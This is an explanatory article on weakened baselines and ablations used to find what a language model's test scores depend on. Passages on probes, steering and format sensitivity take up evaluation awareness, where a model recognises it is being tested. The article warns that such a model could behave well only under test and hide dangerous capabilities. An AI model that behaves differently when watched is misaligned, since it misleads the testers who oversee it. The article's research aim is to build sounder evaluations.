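# Using weakened baseline models to find out what an AI capability depends on

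## What a weakened baseline is and which questions it can answer

A weakened baseline is a model that cannot use one structure in its input, either because its designers withheld that structure or because they chose a design that cannot use it. The structure might be the order of the words, the text more than a few words back, or the question that a list of answers belongs to. Researchers give the weakened baseline and a full model, which receives the unaltered input, the same test and compare their scores. A large gap suggests that the missing structure matters for the test, while a small gap suggests that a model can pass the test without it. Researchers who build language software have used such comparisons mostly to find flaws in their own test sets, but the comparisons are also relevant to the more contested question of what an AI system's abilities depend on.

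### How language models predict, and how researchers score them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, the context, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is a product of such predictions:

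p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. To generate text, a program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Training adjusts the network's weights to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text.

Log loss measures how good these predictions are, and lower is better. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

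Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is a cruder measure than log loss. On a two-choice question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both count as correct, though their log losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Accuracy also means little without knowing the expected score from guessing, which is 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four.

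Some detectors output a score instead of a verdict, such as a number for how much a prompt looks like part of a test. Turning the score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and the accuracy depends on which cut-off is used. AUROC measures performance without a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the cases backwards.

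A recent use of AUROC involves a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations. A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, without changing the network. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether six openly downloadable models represent the difference between being tested and being used. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction.

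On 100 real chat messages and 100 prompts from an honesty test, every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that, of the 10,000 possible pairs of one chat message and one test prompt, the probe at that layer ranked more than 7,000 correctly. Reporting only the best layer makes the result look stronger, and at several layers the score fell below chance, but a control with a random probe was evidence that the separation was not a generic property of activations. Even so, a working probe shows only that the activations carry something that goes along with the label, and it takes further work to establish what that is.

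### Dog bites man

The simplest weakened baseline is a bag-of-words model, which records how often each word occurs in a text but not the order of the words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same record (*bites* once, *dog* once, *man* once), so the model must return the same output for both sentences, even with more training data or a larger network.

Suppose a test is made of sentence pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and the task is to decide whether the man did the biting. A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it gives the same answer for both sentences and is right exactly half the time. Any model that scores above 50% must be using word order, because the sentences in each pair differ in no other way.

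Most real tests contain words that hint at the answer in any order. A longer report of a dog biting a man, for example, will probably mention a bandage or the dog's owner. A bag-of-words model can also recognise a financial report from *stocks* and *investors* without information about who sold what to whom. A pattern like this is a shortcut when it yields right answers on a test without the ability that the test is meant to measure. A weakened baseline loses only what its designers removed, so a model without word order can still use every shortcut based on vocabulary.

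Another weakened baseline is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from only the last few words, using counts of short word sequences. A truncated-context model receives a fixed number of the most recent tokens, and a partial-input baseline receives one part of each test item, such as the answer choices without the question. Researchers can also train an ordinary network on text with the words shuffled. In every case, they need to name a structure and give a good reason to believe that the baseline cannot access it.

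### Fifty, eighty, ninety

Suppose a hypothetical test has 1,000 two-choice questions meant to measure whether a model understands who did what to whom in short news reports. Guessing scores 50%, a bag-of-words model scores 80%, and the full model scores 90%.

The full model scores 40 points above chance and the bag-of-words model scores 30 points above chance, so the bag-of-words model achieves three quarters of the full model's gain over chance. It is much less clear whether this means that three quarters of the full model's ability is word statistics and only the last quarter has anything to do with who did what to whom.

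*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) uses SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. A model given both sentences reached an accuracy of 0.91, and one given only the hypothesis still reached 0.70. Guessing among the three labels would score about 0.33. Dividing the hypothesis-only model's gain over guessing by the full model's gain would attribute nearly two thirds of the full model's gain to patterns in the hypothesis alone.

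### What the two scores are supposed to be about

Many of the errors in such readings come from using one pair of scores to answer three separate questions: one about the test, one about a class of models, and one about a single trained model.

A weakened baseline's score is direct evidence of what a solver can do without on a test. If a bag-of-words model gets 80%, then a solver can get 80% without word order, whether or not the baseline resembles any model that people care about. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) calls a dataset "cheatable" when a model does well on only part of the input. SNLI is cheatable because the paid workers who wrote its hypotheses fell into habits. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) recounts that workers who had to contradict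 a premise often used words like "sleeping" and "cat". Nobody would notice this from reading the examples one at a time because, as Feng and colleagues point out, the pattern appears only in the aggregate, where machine learning finds it.

A researcher might instead want to know what a class of models can extract from an input. In the running example, the 80% score comes from a single training run of one bag-of-words model. A larger network given the same word counts might score 85%, still without any information about word order. A claim about order-blind models in general therefore requires a serious attempt to find one that scores well.

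A text can contain information that a model cannot use. O'Connor and Andreas imagine a context containing a scrambled ("hashed") version of a password, followed by the words that introduce the password itself. In principle, the scrambled string narrows the possibilities to a handful, but no known efficient predictor can recover the password from it. The information a context offers in practice is its usable information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines as how much a given class of models can improve its predictions by seeing an input. Researchers estimate it by training one model with the input and another without, then comparing their losses on fresh text.

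Reliance is a separate question about what this particular trained model uses to reach its answers. Neither accuracy in the running case measures it, because the bag-of-words model is, as Elazar and colleagues put it, "a different model", trained on different inputs, rather than the full model with a part removed. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person who studies from examples with the relevant context cut out. That person can learn only the tricks, but might learn to do the task properly if given complete examples. The full model in the running case may have picked up the telltale words too, or it may reach many of the same answers in another way.

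Finding out whether a full model relies on only part of its input requires experiments on that model. Elazar and colleagues kept the hypothesis, swapped in a premise from an unrelated example, and checked whether the model changed its answer. A model that still predicts "contradiction" after the swap was probably making little use of the premise. When they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its use of the premise, by this measure, fell. Comparing accuracies alone could not have revealed that decline.

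Deleting the premise at test time would be easier, but the result would be harder to interpret. The finished model was not trained on inputs with missing parts, so a change in its answers may come from the unfamiliar input as much as from the missing information. O'Connor and Andreas raise the same worry about shuffling or deleting words in the input of a finished language model.

### Methods that look similar

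"Ablation" can mean removing something from the input, as in a weakened baseline, or switching off part of a trained network. In the second kind, a researcher disables some of the model's units or changes its activations as it runs. Heidari and colleagues changed activations by adding their probe's direction to those of several models during generation. A judging model then rated how far the output showed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. This is evidence about which internal representations can influence a behaviour, but it does not settle which features of the prompt the behaviour depends on. Internal interventions also have their own version of the strangeness problem, since one of the models returned empty responses at some settings.

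Researchers have also long used simple models to judge the quality of new ones. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) compared its convolutional networks, a type of neural network, with a bag-of-words classifier that used the 5,000 most frequent words in each dataset. The networks consistently performed better. The margin does not measure the value of word order, which the classifier ignored, because the two systems also differed in their architecture and in how they represented text. The classifier could still serve as a weakened baseline, but researchers would have to show that those other differences do not explain the gap.

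Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as comparisons between people who do a task with an AI system and a relevant baseline, such as people with only internet access. The baseline in these studies is people working without the AI, whereas a weakened baseline is a model working without part of its input. The two kinds of comparison can easily give different results. For example, a model that answers laboratory questions from shallow word associations might greatly help a novice, provided that the answers are right.

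### Why shallow cues matter for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is a skill that could contribute to extreme harm if someone misused the model or the model itself applied the skill harmfully. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws and helping to build a weapon. Situational awareness is a model's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list situational awareness as a dangerous capability because it would allow a model to behave differently when tested than in use. They propose that developers use test results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it.

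Because these decisions are so serious, it is important to know what a score depends on. If a model passes a test of hazardous knowledge by spotting which answer looks right, its developer may restrict a model that knows very little. Such shortcuts can also hide the effect of a safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed hazardous biology from training data, measured the result with a multiple-choice test, and took separate steps to guard against these shortcuts.

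What looks like situational awareness can be almost entirely sensitivity to format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe to tell standard test questions from ordinary chat requests. It recognised 98.8% of the test questions, but it also labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after she had them rewritten in the layout of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The probe had learned to recognise that layout. A central concern of *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) is likewise that apparent awareness may be sensitivity to such artifacts.

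A shallow cue can still be harmful. A model that behaved well whenever it saw a multiple-choice layout would mislead its testers even if it understood nothing else about its situation. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models are distinguishing tests from real use more often. Testers can fix the problem by rewriting the prompts if the model reacts only to layout, but not if it recognises a test however it is written.

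## Designing the comparison and measuring the gap

Devbunova could tell that her probe detected layout because she changed the layout of ordinary requests and left their content alone. A weakened baseline should likewise lack one structure and otherwise be as good as its designers can make it. Designers can easily neglect the second requirement.

A sound comparison goes through six steps:

1. Write the claim in the form "performance on test T depends on structure S".
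2. List the cheaper structures that could produce the same score.
3. Choose a baseline that keeps those structures and lacks S.
4. Give the baseline and the full model the same data, size, tokeniser, tuning effort and number of random seeds.
5. Check, on an artificial task that requires S, that the baseline falls to chance.
6. Compare the two models item by item, with confidence intervals.

### Stating the claim and choosing the baseline

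A pair of scores can confirm or refute a claim only if the claim names a test and a structure, as in "Accuracy on these 1,000 news questions depends on word order." A broader claim, such as "The model understands who did what to whom," goes beyond what the scores measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A wrong answer key, or test questions that leaked into the training data, can change a score without changing the capability.

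An experiment on reasoning models shows why it matters to describe a test correctly. These models write out their working, known as a reasoning chain, before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains and had the same models answer from the shuffled text. This made almost no difference on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78% either way, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 91.3% to 90.9%.

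A finished chain normally contains the answer, so the test measured whether a model could extract an answer from completed work. The result is little evidence of whether a model could have produced that work out of order, so it does not show that mathematical reasoning is independent of the order of the steps. The result also varies with the test. On CodeElo, a set of programming problems, shuffling the lines lowered OLMo's score from 55.9% to 46.3%, although according to the paper's introduction the loss is below half a point in every domain.

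Listing the simpler structures mostly means thinking of dull explanations. O'Connor and Andreas wanted to know why language models predict better when they receive text from hundreds of tokens back. The earlier text might only reveal the topic, or it might only supply names that will come up again. They tested each possibility with a separate ablation. If researchers leave a simpler structure off the list, the baseline may lose it along with S, and researchers will then credit S with the effect of both.

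A baseline can lose too much in less obvious ways. Language models often split a long word into several tokens, so shuffling tokens destroys words as well as their order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled whole words in the AIME chains, the three models still scored between 62% and 90%. Shuffling tokens cut the scores to between 1% and 16%, a drop that the loss of word order alone cannot explain. O'Connor and Andreas avoided this problem by shuffling words, even though their models process tokens.

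A baseline can also fail in the opposite way, by recovering what its designers removed. For example, shuffling can leave some information intact, and a model that writes freely can rebuild missing text. Chen and colleagues deleted the entire reasoning chain, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the AIME problems by reasoning again when its output length was unrestricted. When they forced it to answer immediately, it solved none, and they used that restriction for their main results.

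### Tuning the baseline as hard as the full model

Researchers may spend weeks tuning the full model they care about and then run the baseline once with default settings. The gap then reflects both the structure the baseline lacks and its poorer tuning. Suppose the bag-of-words model in the news example scored 80%, 10 points below the full model, but would have reached 85% with a better learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Half of the gap would then be due to poor tuning rather than word order.

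Research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, shows how large this effect can be. Many new optimizers are claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten competitors separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (weights). Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Against a properly tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest, so much of the claimed advantage had come from a weak baseline.

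Different designs have different best settings, so giving both models identical settings does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found that the best value for weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Any shared value would handicap at least one of them. A network that receives shuffled text may likewise need a different learning rate from one that receives ordinary text. Both models should instead get equal tuning effort, with the same number of settings tried over an equally wide range. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) makes the same recommendation for optimizers and lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from learning rate and batch size to numerical precision.

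Both models also need to finish training before the comparison. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross late in training, as the learning rate fell, so a comparison made halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

Researchers cannot always hold everything equal in a comparison. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models with different context lengths on the same number of tokens. Longer contexts take more computation per token, so the models with longer contexts used more computation in total. Researchers have to decide which quantity matters for the claim, hold that one equal, and report the other.

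In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how close simple baselines could come to published deep learning methods. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had introduced such methods, and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to write a reasonable baseline for each task. The baselines could not use pretrained weights or graphics processors, and had 30 minutes to run. The researchers then divided each baseline's gain over a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average, by the published method's gain over the same predictor. The median was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method.

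Those baselines cannot show what the published methods depend on, because they do not lack any particular structure and some were neural networks themselves. The average also somewhat overstates performance, since 23 of the 180 attempts produced nothing that could be scored. Counting them as zero lowers the mean from 85.7% to 79.6%, though the median stays the same. Still, the results suggest that many published gaps would shrink if someone worked on the baseline, and that such work now takes little effort.

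### Checking the baseline on an artificial task

The pairs of sentences about a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog are a simple check on a baseline without word order, which should score 50% on them. A score of 60% would mean that the baseline was still getting information about order, or that the pairs differ in some other way. The full model should do well on the same pairs. If it doesn't, the task may be too hard or badly built, and the baseline's failure wouldn't show that the capability depends on word order.

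Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, made a more demanding check with an artificial language. They generated its sentences from a grammar with fixed probabilities, so they could calculate how likely each word was to fill a gap. They calculated this first from the remaining words in order, then from the same words without their order. They also trained versions of BERT, a network that learns by filling in masked words, both with and without a code for each word's position.

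To compare each network's predictions *q* with the true probabilities *p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The sum is over the possible words *y*. The divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with *q* when the truth is *p*, and it is zero when *p* and *q* are the same.

When Lasri and colleagues masked one word, the ordered and unordered calculations gave nearly the same probabilities, and the two networks performed about equally well. As they masked more words, the two sets of probabilities diverged. The network with positions stayed close to the ordered probabilities, and the network without positions stayed close to the unordered ones.

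The network without positions did worse, but it came close to the best predictions that any model without word order could make. This is strong evidence that the network lacked order information and was adequately trained. The experiment also shows why a small gap can be uninformative. With one word masked, the task barely required word order, so removing positions could make little difference. Researchers can check a baseline this way only on artificial text, because nobody knows the true probabilities for a natural language.

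It also helps to check that the baseline still performs well where S is irrelevant, because removing a structure from training data can damage other abilities. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 worked solutions, which raised its average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the solutions with random ones, the average was still 62.0%. When they replaced every digit, it fell to 2.7%, far below the score before fine-tuning. Training on the corrupted solutions had broken an ability the model already had, so the drop from 66.3% to 2.7% doesn't measure how much the correct digits had taught it.

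### Comparing item by item

Two percentages from the same test don't show which questions each model got right. Suppose that, of the 1,000 news questions, both models get 770 right, only the full model gets another 130 right, only the bag-of-words model gets another 30 right, and neither gets the last 70 right. The totals are 900 for the full model and 800 for the bag-of-words model, as before.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and working with those differences. If dᵢ is the difference on question *i* and *n* is the number of questions, then:

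standard error = √( Var(d) / n )

95% confidence interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Here the differences are +1 on 130 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on the rest. Their average is 0.10 and their variance is 0.15, which gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points and an interval from 7.6 to 12.4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from 6.9 to 13.1. The paired interval is narrower because the two models tend to answer the same questions correctly. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the paired interval would run from about 2 to 18 points.

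Questions about the same passage are not independent, and ignoring this makes the interval too narrow. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups. Accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If the news test asks ten questions about each report, the analysis should treat the reports as the independent units.

When a study has several baselines, comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models that answer the same questions, using a single test of whether their average scores are equal. For two models, the test leads to the same conclusion as Miller's.

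These intervals all account for variation in the questions but not in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. If three more runs of the bag-of-words model scored 76%, 81% and 84%, an interval of 7.6 to 12.4 points would be far too narrow for a claim about the model's design rather than one trained copy.

### Usable information

Even an item-by-item comparison of accuracy hides changes in confidence, which usable information registers because it is based on log loss. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, V stands for a class of models, X for the input and Y for what they predict:

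I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach when predicting Y without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any model in V can reach with X. If V contained every possible function, the difference between the two would be ordinary mutual information, which doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction takes, so even a scrambled password would count as informative about the original.

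To estimate it, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned one copy of a model with the inputs and another with the inputs left blank. They also defined a version for a single example:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the model trained with inputs, g is the one trained on blanks, and *y* is the correct label. On a task with three equally common labels, g gives the correct label a probability of about 1/3. If g′ gives it 0.9, the input is worth 1.4 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the value is −1.7 bits, so the input made the correct label less likely on that example.

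Usable information cannot be negative, although the values for individual examples can be. The definition requires that the models in V be able to ignore the input, so the best model with the input is never worse than the best model without it. Estimates of usable information can still be negative, because researchers calculate them with whichever models their training produced, not the best models in V.

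Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) state this assumption for current models in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. They note that nothing guarantees that a large model's training ends at the best possible predictor, so they have to assume that it does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to measure how much product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, reveal about whether an AI shopping assistant would select the product. Across more than six million listings, this usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible rise. They also ran the analysis on regulated text, where they expected no change, and found none, which makes it less likely that the rise came from the method.

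Overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples, distorts the estimate of usable information more often than it lowers accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, the estimate was at its lowest, though accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models gave less probability to correct answers well before they began to choose wrong ones. Researchers who use accuracy to decide when to stop training may therefore report too little usable information.

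### Ablated information

O'Connor and Andreas turned usable information into a measure of what one structure contributes. They start with a model that receives only recent text, add a stretch of earlier text, and then damage that earlier text in a specific way. Ablated information is the share of the benefit that disappears:

ablated information = (L_ablated − L_full) / (L_without − L_full)

Each L is a separately trained model's log loss on fresh text. L_without is for the model without the extra context, L_full is for the model with it, and L_ablated is for the model with a damaged version of that context.

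Suppose the losses are 3.20 without the extra context, 3.00 with it and 3.03 with the ablated version. The ablated information is (3.03 − 3.00) / (3.20 − 3.00) = 0.03 / 0.20, or 15%, so the ablation removed 15% of what the extra context had contributed. This does not mean that the structure accounts for 15% of the model's ability, since the model already had most of that ability without the extra context.

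The formula is sensitive to uneven training. If researchers undertrain the ablated model and it reaches a loss of 3.06 instead of 3.03, the result doubles to 30%, which exaggerates the importance of the structure. Undertraining the full model has the opposite effect and can hide the structure's importance. If better training would have brought the full model's loss down from 3.00 to 2.97, the true figure would be 0.06 / 0.23, or 26%, rather than the reported 15%.

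Ellington and colleagues use the same arithmetic but put the baseline's gain in the numerator, so their figure is the share recovered, while ablated information is the share lost. The three quarters from the news example is a share recovered.

### Shuffling and deleting Wikipedia

O'Connor and Andreas, who introduced the measure, used networks with the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained each one from scratch, with default settings, on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from English Wikipedia. The model without extra context received up to 512 preceding tokens, and the full model received 512 more. For each ablation, they trained another model, which received 512 tokens of damaged text followed by up to 512 tokens of ordinary text. They scored all the models on fresh text and averaged the results over two random seeds.

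The results cover two distances from the damaged text. At mid range, the models predicted the first 256 tokens after it, so there was little ordinary text in between. At long range, they predicted the next 256 tokens, with at least 256 ordinary tokens in between.

| What happened to the added context | Information lost, mid range | Information lost, long range |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
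| Groups of three words shuffled across the whole context | 31% | 50% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Groups of three shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Sentences shuffled, each left intact | 17% | 14% |
| Older text from the same article used instead | 55% | 69% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |

These models use word order in distant text, since shuffling all the words removed most of the long-range benefit. But much of the benefit depends on which words are near each other. Shuffling within groups of three, which can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", removed only 14% of the mid-range benefit.

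A complete shuffle did more harm at long range, even though the text there is further away, likely because a bag of words mainly conveys an article's topic and vocabulary. That information helps a model with little ordinary text, but 256 ordinary tokens already indicate the topic. Older text from the same article also helped less at long range, which fits this explanation. This result also counts against the idea that distant context only reveals the topic, and the results for names and quantities count against the idea that it only supplies names.

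Deleting words did surprisingly little damage. Keeping only the nouns caused a 20% loss at mid range, and keeping nouns and verbs caused a 13% loss. (In the paper's abstract, the loss from keeping only nouns is below 15%.) At long range, keeping only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave better predictions than the full text.

Deleting words cannot add information, so the full model must have performed worse than the best one in its class. O'Connor and Andreas suspected overfitting, because their model's perplexity (the exponential of its log loss) was about 11% worse on fresh text than on its training text. With fewer words to memorise, the model may have generalised better. As a further test, they replaced the deleted words with nouns and verbs from even earlier in the article. This helped slightly at mid range and hurt slightly at long range, as one would expect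 if overfitting was the cause.

The same problem affects the other results. If the full model overfitted more than the ablated ones, its loss was too high and the percentages in the table are too low. Small differences, such as the one between 14% and 16%, are also weakly supported because the experiments used only two seeds and default settings. The large effects are more reliable, and they persisted when the added context was twice as long.

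The total benefit was also small. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or roughly 0.04 in log loss. The 84% at long range is a share of that improvement, and it does not measure how much the models depend on word order within the sentence they are completing.

### Retraining or testing a finished model

All of these figures come from retrained ablations, in which each model was trained on text damaged in the same way as its test text. A test-time ablation damages only the text used to test a finished model, as Khandelwal and colleagues did in 2018. O'Connor and Andreas ran both kinds side by side. For the test-time version, they trained one more model and sometimes replaced its earlier context with blank padding during training, so that the padding, at least, would be familiar in the test.

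The two methods agreed fairly well on small disturbances, such as changing the order of three-word groups within a sentence, but disagreed sharply on deleted words. Keeping only certain parts of speech hurt the finished model badly, although models trained on such text lost little or even improved. The remaining text still held most of the useful information, but the finished model had never learned to use it in text without words like "the" and "of".

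A retrained ablation shows whether a model of a certain class can do well on the test without the structure, while a test-time ablation shows how one finished model performs when the structure is removed. The test-time result is closer to a measure of reliance, provided that the unfamiliar input did not cause the drop. The result is easier to interpret when the finished model performs just as well after the change. Unfamiliar input would normally have lowered the score, so the model probably was not relying on the structure for that test. A small gap after retraining does not support the same conclusion, because the full model may use a structure that another model can do without.

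How a model was trained also affects how much accuracy it loses when information is removed at test time. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the same field as the question. Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when supporting documents were available at test time but lowered it when they were removed. So the model that did best with documents did worse without them than a model trained without relevant ones. Testing only the first model with and without documents would exaggerate how much the questions require them.

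Reasoning chains show a similar contrast. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the lines of a finished chain barely affected the mathematics answers. Li and colleagues trained a model on 4,618 solutions with shuffled reasoning steps, then tested it on ordinary problems. It averaged 56.1%, slightly below its 56.7% before training, so shuffling removed the entire benefit of training on the solutions. Together, the experiments suggest that order matters a great deal for learning to produce a chain of reasoning and much less for reading an answer off one. The second experiment shuffled only the training data, whereas a full retrained ablation would damage the test input in the same way.

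Cost often determines which method researchers use. O'Connor and Andreas needed about 100 training runs, which is manageable with small networks, but most people could not afford that many with the largest current ones. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but a fine-tuned baseline has already learned from huge amounts of undamaged text, so it has had access to the structure it is supposed to lack.

Many researchers therefore work with models that are already trained. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures how far back word order matters by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B up to 1,024 tokens of context, first in order and then shuffled, without further training either model. The paper uses the models to study human language, so it matters that the gap between the two conditions reflects both the information lost by shuffling and the effect of giving the models unfamiliar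 input.

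## N-gram baselines: how much is explained by short word sequences

An n-gram model takes less compute to build than most weakened baselines, because researchers count word sequences instead of training a network. It predicts each word from only the previous n−1 words and, unlike a bag-of-words model, takes their order into account. It cannot generalise between similar phrases, so counts for "dog bites" don't help it predict "puppy bites".

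### Counting and backing off

A unigram model ignores the context and gives each word its overall frequency. A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a trigram model uses two. In the simplest version, a word's probability is the share of times it followed the same context in the training text:

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

Suppose a collection of news reports contains "dog bites" 20 times, followed by "man" 8 times, "the" 6 times, "postman" 4 times and "child" twice. A trigram model then gives "man" a probability of 8/20, or 0.4, after "dog bites". It gives "mayor" a probability of 0, so a single "dog bites mayor" in the test text would make its log loss infinite.

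The usual remedy is to back off, which means dropping the earliest word of the context and counting again. If "bites" occurs 100 times and "mayor" follows it once, the estimate becomes 0.01. If "mayor" never follows "bites", the model uses the overall frequency of "mayor", say 50 in a million.

The probabilities of the four words that followed "dog bites" already add up to 1, so backing off to give "mayor" a probability of 0.01 takes the total above 1. Katz backoff lowers the probabilities of the observed sequences to keep the total at 1. A cruder method, Stupid Backoff, skips this correction and treats the results as scores rather than probabilities. Interpolation avoids the problem by always taking a weighted average of the estimates from longer and shorter sequences. With equal weights, the bigram estimate for "mayor" after "bites" is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.00005, or about 0.005.

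### Counting a whole training corpus

A larger n captures more context, but the number of different sequences grows almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that a table of all the five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Researchers therefore usually stopped at n = 5 and kept only the frequent sequences.

Infini-gram replaces the table with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "dog bites man bites dog", the list is:

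- position 4: bites dog
- position 2: bites man bites dog
- position 5: dog
- position 1: dog bites man bites dog
- position 3: man bites dog

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a sequence next to each other. To count "bites", a program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates the number of entries in that range, here two. It can find each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

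Liu and colleagues built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine without graphics processors. Counting a sequence of any length then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, so they could drop the limit on n. To predict the next token, their ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the corpus, and uses what followed it there. The model backs off to a shorter context only when the longer one is missing from the corpus, so its probabilities always add up to 1, though many are 0.

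"Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" built an n-gram model with no fixed length limit from counts over 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and tested it on other documents from the same collection. The model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Documents that overlapped heavily with the test text were removed before counting, because the model could otherwise have copied its answers from another version of the test document.

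Researchers can run an n-gram model as a baseline on the same test as the full model, compare the two models' predictions token by token, or generate text with the n-gram model and measure how well the full model predicts that text.

### Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?

The best-studied n-gram baseline comes from a dispute about how children learn grammar. To turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one gives "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?", which is ungrammatical. The correct rule is to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, wherever it appears, so the rule depends on the structure of the sentence. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few questions of this kind to learn the rule from them, and must be born with some knowledge of linguistic structure.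 This is the best-known example of the "poverty of the stimulus" argument.

In 2005, Reali and Christiansen challenged the argument with a bigram model in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*. They trained it on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children aged 13 to 21 months, none of which was a question of this kind. They then tested it on 100 pairs of questions, one grammatical and one not, and the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability in 96 pairs. In an earlier report, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, they got 95 correct with bigrams and 92 with trigrams. They concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect statistical evidence to separate the right questions from the wrong ones, and that the assumptions behind the argument might need reappraisal.

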